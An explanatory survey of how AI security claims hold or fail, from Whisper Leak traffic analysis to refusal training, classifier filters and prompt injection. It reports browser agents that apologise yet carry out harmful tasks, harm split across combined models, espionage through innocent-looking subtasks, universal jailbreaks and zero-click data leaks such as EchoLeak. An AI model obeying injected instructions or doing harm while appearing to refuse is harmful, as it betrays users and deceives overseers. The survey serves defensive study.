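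Spectre leaked data through channels that the seL4 developers had excluded in writing, so it did not refute their proofs. It was even consistent with their assumption that the hardware works correctly, at least if "correctly" means that each instruction gives the result in the processor's manual, since the manual does not specify how long instructions take or what they leave in the cache. The written assumptions already showed in 2017 that timing was an open problem, but people who had heard only that seL4 was "proved secure" would not have known this. Members of the seL4 team later argued that no kernel could close such channels completely until processor makers promised more about timing. The Wi-Fi proofs had also lacked a statement of what one part needs from another.

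### Chatbot topics in encrypted traffic

Language models also guess ahead to save time. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and a large model checks them, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) collects three papers on leaks from designs like this. One of them, by Carlini and Nasr (2024), showed that someone who watches the encrypted traffic between a user and a remote model can learn about the content of the messages from the timing of the responses. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that another team inferred the length of each token (a word or piece of a word) from the size of encrypted packets, and in many cases used these lengths to reconstruct the answer.

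The leak arises because most chatbots stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, hides the content of each piece but not its timing or approximate length. An internet provider or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network can record both. The imaginary hospital had this problem with the messages from its cancer clinic.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested how much an observer could learn from these patterns alone, using 28 popular models from major providers. They sent each model more than 21,000 queries, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*. Some of the queries asked in various ways about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and the rest were unrelated. The researchers recorded the sizes and timings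 of the encrypted packets and trained machine-learning classifiers to tell the two groups apart.

They measured the classifiers by precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the observer flags. Their summary score, AUPRC, is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 100%. The classifiers often scored above 98%.

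In practice, few conversations concern any one topic, which makes the observer's task much harder. If there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags only 1% of the unrelated ones would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one. McDonald and Bar Or report that precision stayed high even at this ratio. For many models, every conversation the classifier flagged was on the topic, although it found only 5–20% of the conversations about it.

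The researchers must have extrapolated the last result from a more even mix, because at 10,000 to one, a set of 21,000 queries would contain only about two on the topic. Even if all 21,000 had been unrelated and none had caused a false alarm, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate was below about 1 in 7,000. At 10,000 to one, that would still allow one or two false alarms for each conversation on the topic. The experiment shows clearly that topics leak, but it is weaker evidence that a government could pick individuals out of a whole country's traffic without accusing many innocent people.

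The researchers told the vendors before publishing. TechNadu's *LLM Side-Channel Attack ‘Whisper Leak’ Exposes Encrypted Communications* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and several others introduced fixes, while models from some other vendors remained exposed. OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer to obscure its size. Microsoft judged that this made the attack no longer a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in batches, and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none gave complete protection. A provider could hide the pattern entirely by sending every answer at the same length and pace, but short answers would then use as much data as long ones, and users would wait longer for them.

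TLS worked as designed throughout. A company that promises its customers "your conversations are encrypted" is making a true claim about one component. But a customer who asks a chatbot about a tumour or a tax investigation probably takes this as a claim about the whole system, that outsiders won't find out what the conversation is about. That claim was often false for streaming chatbots without a fix.

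### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Until recently, projects like seL4 were too expensive for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had small test programs for fuzzing these libraries, which means feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems. Each theorem covers every input up to a certain size, whereas a fuzzer that tries millions of inputs can still miss one that causes a crash.

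It matters little that an AI model wrote the proofs because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small proof checker rejects every invalid step, however much nonsense the model produces. What the theorems cover is more important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes most of the limits of that coverage, and the table compares them with some of what falls outside.

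| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs that call the libraries | Applications that call the libraries in other ways |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs that do one thing at a time | Programs that run several threads at once |
| Machine code for RISC-V processors in a model of Linux | Machine code for other processors, and the quirks of real chips |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong answers that cause no crash, and leaks through timing |

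The result is valuable within these bounds. Memory errors are among the most common flaws that attackers use to take over computers, and AI systems can now find and exploit them easily. Trying to prove the theorems also exposed faults that years of testing had missed. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of these faults, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In such cases the theorem holds for the corrected code, and anyone still running the old version still has the fault.

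The limit to RISC-V is serious for now, because most laptops, phones and servers use other processors. A compiler produces different machine code for each type, so the proof does not carry over. Other teams are already moving past this limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers.

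Google DeepMind has gone furthest towards connecting the levels that were left separate in the Wi-Fi case. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to verify the reference code of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. It proved security properties of the protocol, such as that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages, and connected them to the unmodified machine code. Green had asked for this kind of proof in 2017. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people have to trust, which greatly reduces what a human reviewer has to read. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could still undermine the conclusion, however carefully a machine had checked the rest.

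Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the scarce skill is now deciding what to prove and which features of the world to include. They work for a firm that sells verification services and have an interest in saying so, but the Wi-Fi case supports them, since the 2005 proof failed to protect anyone from KRACK because of what its model covered. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean so many different things.

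Choosing what to prove is even harder for AI systems. Claude could turn fuzz tests into theorems because everyone agrees on what a crash is and a computer can recognise one. Nobody has defined a harmful answer, or an action the user would not have wanted, as precisely, so there is no such theorem to prove about a chatbot. The library proofs cover conventional software that an AI model helped to verify, and they do not guarantee how the model itself behaves.

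Security proofs can make the software around a model much stronger by ruling out many attacks through it. This software includes the programs an AI assistant needs to open files, decode images and encrypt connections, and the kernel that keeps a sandbox's contents inside. But even a fully verified program for reading documents will correctly pass every word of a document to the assistant, including any words that the assistant then mistakes for instructions.

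## Refusal training and filters on AI models

No one has a mathematical proof of which requests a chatbot will refuse, so developers train it to refuse harmful ones and then count how often it does. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing, some of which explains how to make poisons or break into computers. Developers then train it on sample conversations, rewarding a refusal when the request is harmful and a useful answer when it is harmless. Eventually the model refuses most requests that resemble the harmful samples. This training changes how the model responds to requests but does not erase what it learned earlier. The model also usually has little information about a request beyond the text of the conversation.

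The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. If a tester sends 500 such requests and the model declines 495, the rate is 99%. This is a component claim about one model, and it applies to those 500 requests, typed into a chat window and marked by a particular grader. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so developers also measure how often a model declines harmless requests.

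Neither number measures harm. Someone who concludes from the 99% that people can't use the model to hurt anyone assumes that the model behaves the same way outside chat, that nobody can make up for its refusals with another model, and that harmful requests look harmful.

### Models that refused in chat and complied in a browser

A browser agent is a language model that completes tasks in a web browser by reading pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat still refuse them when controlling a browser.

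The researchers assembled 100 harmful tasks. In 47, the agent had to produce harmful content, such as a malicious email, and in the other 53 it had to do something harmful on a website, such as manipulating a form. They adapted tasks from existing chatbot tests with as few changes as possible. For instance, a request to write a blackmail message became a request to write one and send it to a given address. The agents worked on 40 imitation websites, so the tests harmed nobody. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5.

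The agents carried out harmful instructions more often than the same models did in chat, and the gap was especially large for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Kumar and colleagues report that when human red-teamers tried to get past the refusals, the agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and the one based on o1-preview attempted 63. The premise about conditions had failed because the developers had shown that the models refuse in chat, not when they run as agents.

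Some agents apologized, wrote that they could not help, and then carried out the task. A grader who read only the text would have counted these as refusals. Kumar and colleagues suggest that refusal training may have rewarded the wording of a refusal without teaching the model to stop. They also suspect that web pages and lists of clicks look too different from the short chats used in training, and that developers cannot foresee every situation an agent will meet.

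In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang et al. (2025) found that neither a long input nor access to tools was enough on its own to make a model comply with a harmful request. They trace the agents' weakness to three design choices. First, the software puts the user's request into the system prompt, which is normally reserved for the developer's instructions. Second, the model acts in many small steps. Third, at each step it processes a running record of what it has observed and done. All three concern the software around the model, so a team could change any of them without changing the refusal training or the model's refusal score.

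Chiang et al. also warn that tests on mock websites can mislead. An agent might behave differently on an obviously fake page, so the compliance rates may be too high or too low for real websites. The models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison between chat and browser is more reliable, because the same models received nearly the same requests in both.

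### Harmful work divided between safe models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines what happens when people have access to more than one model. A frontier model (one of the most capable available) may pass a safety test because it refuses the harmful task, while a weak model may pass because it isn't capable of the task. Each developer can truthfully report that their model does not produce the harmful result.

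Jones and colleagues define the problem formally. Let M be the set of models a person can use, and let r(o) = 1 if an output o does the harm and 0 if it does not. At each turn the person picks a model from M and a prompt, based on all earlier outputs, and succeeds as soon as some output has r(o) = 1. Testing one model at a time covers only the case where M contains a single model, so it can miss harm that a person can do only by combining models.

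Their main experiment used 100 advanced university-level programming problems, with three possible security flaws for each, making 300 cases. The goal was a working program that contained the chosen flaw. The researchers paired three versions of Claude 3, which nearly always refused to write such code, with five weaker models that mostly complied. The Claude models received only the ordinary programming problems, which were harmless to answer. GPT-4 judged the finished programs. For each weak model, the table shows the better result from two ways of using it alone, and its result when paired with Claude 3 Opus, which never succeeded by itself.

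| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Llama 2 70B is the clearest example. It and Opus would each have looked safe when tested separately, but together they succeeded in more than 40% of cases. The two Mistral models are poorer examples, since each already succeeded about a quarter of the time alone. When the researchers had one model handle every stage of the work, it did not do as well, so the gain came from combining models. They found similar effects for hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images.

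Jones and colleagues expect the danger to grow as both weak and frontier models improve, but their evidence that better frontier models increase it is thin. With Llama 2 70B, the success rate was 39.0% using the smallest Claude model and 42.7% using the largest, a difference that chance could easily explain. The choice of weak model mattered much more, although Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller 7B version. GPT-4's judgements could also be wrong, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between 3% and 43%.

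Using two models gives no new ability to someone who can already write flawed code. Jones and colleagues therefore limit their argument to people who want to automate the work and to tasks too hard for any human. Within those limits, the experiment contradicts the premise about routes. Opus refused every harmful request it should have refused, but the harm could be done without sending it one.

A single model can be enough for an attack if its users divide up the work and hide the purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, in subtasks that each looked innocent. Its refusal training depended on requests showing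 a harmful purpose, and most of these did not. Anthropic discovered the campaign from activity on its service and closed the accounts.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general argument about users' hidden purposes in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

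Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary questions about biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. More skilful refusal training would not solve this, because the request lacks the information that separates good uses from bad ones.

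Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit where the harm would occur, as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites already do. They argue that red-teamers should stop asking whether people can misuse a model, since "the answer is always yes", and should instead give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that finds a serious misuse it cannot prevent would have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. They also recommend measuring marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

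They apply the argument mainly to misuse, and say it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. They also grant that a few kinds of content, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them.

In May 2024 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thinks they make important points but go too far. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, while other safeguards belong in the surrounding system or the place of use. He thinks choosing the right level takes skill and care, and he objects to blanket statements that rule out either kind of safeguard.

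The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a model contains enough information to settle if a use is safe, while O'Keefe asks whether changing the model can make harm less likely. It can do so even when the model can't tell good users from bad ones. Suppose a fraction q of the people who send a certain request mean harm. An answer allows each of them to do extra damage D, and gives everyone else a benefit B. Refusing everybody is better on balance when

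qD > (1 − q)B

In this invented example, one sender in 1,000 intends harm, and one unit is the benefit of helping one honest sender. If the request is for a work email, the harmful sender could do 100 units of damage. Refusing all 1,000 people would prevent that damage but lose 999 units of benefit, so the model should write the email. If the request is for detailed help with a nerve agent, the harmful sender could do a million units of damage. Refusing would prevent that damage and lose the same 999 units of benefit, so the model should refuse, even though it has equally little information about the sender in both cases.

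Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this in a footnote. They had originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented, so these images fit the rule. They agreed, but added that refusing to make any nude images was still a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails. O'Keefe could use this refusal as an example of an intervention on the model that is justified by weighing its benefits and drawbacks.

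People still disagree about how often the benefits of model-level safeguards outweigh their drawbacks. D is only the extra damage that the answer makes possible. If another model will give the same help, D shrinks towards zero and refusing achieves little. Jones and colleagues' results therefore count against relying on refusals wherever a weaker model can do the harmful part, but they count less where that part is so difficult that only a frontier model can do it.

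### Attack material left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to limit what a model can do. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) call this capability control and argue that it should be a separate goal from alignment. Alignment often depends on context and preferences, whereas capability control sets firm limits that should hold even when someone tries to get round them. Developers can apply it to the training data, the model's internal workings, or the system around the model.

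The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried the first of these in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Refusals had done little to restrain its previous model, Kimi K3. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. According to NIST, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks or developing exploits, programs that use a security flaw.

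Moonshot then gave the model much more training, and its ability to write exploits rose. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the rise to security material in two stages of training. It removed that material from both stages, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

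The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The test was probably very small, because all four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18). No smaller test could produce them, and a larger one could do so only by coincidence. If there were 21 tasks, the extra training raised the number solved from 7 to 19, and leaving out the attack material lowered it to 17. A model could easily gain or lose two tasks by luck, so the real effect of the removal might be close to zero or much larger than 9.5 points.

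Even if the result is accurate, it partly supports both sides of the dispute. O'Keefe is right that the model can be a sensible place to intervene, and for open models it is one of the few places where the developer can. Narayanan and Kapoor see monitoring as a safety advantage of closed models, because the company can review an account's past requests for abuse. Moonshot cannot do this for copies that run on other people's computers. The Decoder quotes the UK institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" as open models get better at hacking. However, anything Moonshot removed before the release stays out of the copies until someone trains it back in.

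The score of 81% supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Moonshot removed the material that was plainly about security, but the model still wrote working exploits for most of the flaws. A model that is good at programming will have much of the skill an attacker needs, just as a model that writes good emails can write phishing emails. The same skill is useful for defence, and Moonshot argues that teams checking old code for flaws need it. The model cannot distinguish an attacker running it from a defender. The surest protection against exploits for disclosed flaws is also outside the model, in the updates that software makers issue to fix them.

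The case also exposes a weakness in judging models by marginal risk: every release can look harmless compared with the last one while the ability available to everybody keeps rising. Releasing K3.1 Pro seems to add little danger because V4.1-Flash scored higher, and DeepSeek could defend its next model by pointing to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot made a related argument that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. People can use those models only through services where the company can add filters and close accounts, so they would not pose the same risk as K3.1 Pro even if they were equally capable.

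### Filters that judged requests and replies separately

Companies that run their own models can put classifiers around them. Anthropic described its system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid, and had a language model generate example conversations from it. They used these to train one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the reply as the model wrote it. The second classifier could cut the reply off partway through.

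Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most of a set of forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of a model guarded by classifiers, and none found a strategy that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers retrained the classifiers and adjusted their thresholds. In an automated test, 4.4% of attacks on the new version succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It needed 23.7% more computing power.

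These figures come from two different systems, though they are easy to combine by mistake. The early version withstood 3,000 hours of attack, and its replacement had the low rate of refusing harmless requests. When the paper came out, no single system had achieved both. Anthropic then opened an updated version to the public for a week in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

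Further testing found a gap between the two classifiers, like the one between the handshake and the encryption in Wi-Fi. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some replies look harmless unless one has also read the request, and the second classifier checked replies without the request. Each classifier could make a reasonable decision about its half of the conversation, and the pair could still let a harmful exchange through.

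The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. They asked red-teamers to attack both systems, and later a version of the new one that needed less compute. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

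| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Request and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Judged together, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The rate fell by about half, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the old system and the first exchange classifier were equally hard to break, luck alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in four. The similar rate for the two-stage version makes luck a less likely explanation, although its testers worked with different questions and rewards. The time attackers needed is further evidence against luck. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the first exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

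### Cheaper filters and the limits of red-teaming

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues built the two-stage version. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total, to a bigger classifier that decides whether to block them. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the big one. If the small one uses 1 unit per exchange, then 100 exchanges take 100 units in the first stage and 10 × 3 = 30 units in the second. The first stage accounts for 100/130 of the compute, or 77%, which matches the figure the researchers report.

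Harm gets through this two-stage system if either classifier misses it, because the big classifier checks only what the small one flags. The two stages therefore don't provide defence in depth. To use invented figures, if the small classifier missed 2% of harmful exchanges and the big one missed 5% of those that reached it, the system would miss 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%, more than the big one alone. The researchers dealt with this by making the first stage flag exchanges very readily. This was practical because a false alarm there leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

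The final version comes closer to having real layers. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model produces internally as it writes, which adds almost no computation. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier, and the two seem to catch partly different things. In a trial on real traffic, where the filter's decisions had no effect on users, it flagged one in 2,000 exchanges. It used less than a fortieth of the computation of the first exchange classifier. After more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody had found a single attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

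That is strong evidence about the attackers who took part, but a footnote about the earlier two-stage version describes more successful ones. No single attack in the paid programme had answered all eight questions at close to full detail, yet expert red-teamers working outside it found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had tested only through the programme, its threat model would have left these people out, and nobody could have seen the omission from the results.

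The definition of success also leaves out someone who lacks a single piece of information, because a system with no universal jailbreak could still give them that one answer. It is still sensible to concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are especially dangerous because they help an attacker at every stage of a project.

All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the case for refusing is strongest because one detailed answer could contribute to enormous damage and few people have a good reason to ask for it. A filter for phishing would do much worse. It could check the request and the reply together and still detect nothing wrong, because neither contains the dangerous attachment.

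*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying the missing context by checking users' identities or institutional affiliations, which are harder to fake than a story typed into a chat. A virologist at a verified laboratory could then get an answer that the system would refuse to give an anonymous user. The checks would keep out most strangers, but not a malicious employee of the laboratory.

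## AI assistants that read untrusted text

Developers use refusal training and filters mostly against users who want to do harm. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker is a third person who puts instructions in text the assistant will read. For example, an accountant might ask an assistant to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices to a stranger. If the assistant forwards them, it has obeyed someone who had no right to use it.

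A high refusal rate helps little here, because forwarding invoices is ordinary office work. The model would have to identify the source of the request, which it can't do reliably because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails all reach it as one sequence of tokens.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains how programmers solved the database problem. Websites used to paste visitors' text into database commands, so a visitor could type something that the database ran as part of the command. Programmers now fix the structure of the command first and add the visitor's text afterwards, so the database treats it only as data. This works because database commands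 have a strict grammar. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the combination that lets an attacker steal data. The assistant can read private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. Taking away any one of these stops the theft:

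| Missing ability | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|
| Reading outside text | The attacker's instructions never reach the assistant |
| Reading private data | The assistant may obey, but it has nothing secret to send |
| Sending information out | The assistant may collect secrets, but the attacker never receives them |

The third ability, sending data out, is easy to overlook. Willison counts loading an image or showing the user a link as sending, because a web address can carry data. A mailbox can supply all three abilities, since strangers can write to it, it holds private messages and it sends mail.

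Testing the parts separately would not reveal the problem. The model refuses harmful requests, the search tool returns only files that the user may open, and the mail tool delivers each message to the address it receives, but together they could still email the user's files to a stranger. The tools rely on the model to pass on only the user's requests, and the model cannot tell which requests are the user's. Willison is especially worried about people who connect tools from several makers, because no maker is then responsible for the combination.

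The table covers only theft. An assistant that cannot send anything out may still delete files or give its user a false summary if an attacker puts instructions to do so in the text it reads.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their emails, files and chats. It searches for relevant items and adds them to the model's input, so a stranger's email can end up beside confidential documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) that let a single email make Copilot leak private data to the sender. The leak could happen when an employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called this an "LLM Scope Violation".

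Copilot had several safeguards, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past each one. The paper's account implies that each safeguard relied on something another part of the system did not provide.

| Safeguard | What it did | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Let only employees question Copilot | Outsiders' text not influencing the answers |
| Injection classifier | Blocked emails that looked like instructions to an AI | Such instructions looking different from ordinary business mail |
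| Link filter | Removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The model writing links only in the form the filter recognised |
| Browser rule | Loaded images only from approved addresses | Approved services not contacting other sites on request |

The classifier could miss an occasional email without harm if no data could leave afterwards, and the link filter could miss an unusual link if the browser refused to load it. But the browser trusted Microsoft's own Teams service, which had a feature that fetched outside pages to preview them. The feature worked as intended, but data could also leave through it.

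The attack had to defeat every layer of this defence, so the researchers looked for a gap in each one and then wrote a single email that exploited all of them.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on June 11. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming outside mail, and customers have since reportedly gained an option to keep outside messages away from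 Copilot in some situations.

Willison lists fourteen cases from before EchoLeak, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. They are hard to reconcile with Reddy and Gujral's statement that people had considered such attacks largely theoretical until EchoLeak. Willison notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the researchers had used to get data out.

Such a fix leaves the three abilities in place, and researchers have kept finding other ways to get data out of Microsoft's assistants. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a May 2026 leak in Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without asking permission. Opening such an email could load external images and send data out. SearchLeak followed in June and required the victim to click a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so phishing filters were unlikely to block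 it, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026).

On December 3, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed all three between September 17 and November 15, and that the researchers who found them knew of no real attacks. The data could leave through an image, a link to a saved file, or code, and a documented block on traffic leaving a sandbox had failed.

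### Twelve defences tested again

Many researchers have tried to make models or filters recognise injected instructions, and their results often looked excellent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but in the new tests more than 90% succeeded against most of the defences. One model trained to ignore injected instructions had let through 2% of attacks on a standard benchmark but let through 96% of the new ones.

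The difference came from the attackers. The original tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues let their attackers study each defence and revise their attacks after seeing the results. Some of the attackers were programs, and others were entrants in an online competition that drew more than 500 people. On a subset of the tests that compared the two, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

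A fixed list overstates a defence's strength for a mathematical reason. Let s(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds. A test on n listed attacks measures the average:

(s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n

An attacker who can search for the best attack cares about the highest success rate among all possible attacks, including those not on the test list. If a filter stops all 1,000 attacks on the list but always lets through one unlisted sentence, the measured success rate is 0%, while an attacker who finds that sentence succeeds 100% of the time. Designers widen this gap between measured and actual risk when they train a defence on the same kinds of attacks they later use to test it.

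The new figures do not predict how often attacks succeed in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, and the program attacking each filter received the filter's confidence score on every attempt. Ordinary criminals may have neither. The researchers still recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attacks, since they take few resources to run.

Willison sets a harsher standard, arguing that stopping 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in application security because an attacker will look for the other 1%. Test results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, partly support him. Narisetty and colleagues report that attacks on it in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. But if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded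 more than 99% of the time. Some targets must have been much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts do not always succeed.

### CaMeL and the meeting notes

The alternative is to assume that outside text may fool the model and to arrange the system so that this does little damage. Willison proposed such a design in April 2023, using two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

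Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in that design and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with one of their examples. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. Suppose that an attacker can edit those notes. CaMeL handles the request in four stages:

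1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a name. It cannot add a step to the program or change the order of the steps.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and attaches tags to every piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes two kinds, one for where the data came from and one for who may read it. Anything the program derives from the notes also gets the tag for the notes.
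4. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might allow the document to go only to people who already have permission to read it.

The table compares this with the simpler designs.

| What the attacker puts in the notes | One model with all the tools | Two models | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to send every file to the attacker | May obey | Cannot obey, since the plan has no such step | Cannot obey |
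| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | Sends the document to the attacker | Sends the document to the attacker | Blocks the message or asks the user |
| The name of a secret document | Sends Bob the secret document | Sends Bob the secret document | Sends it only if Bob may read it |

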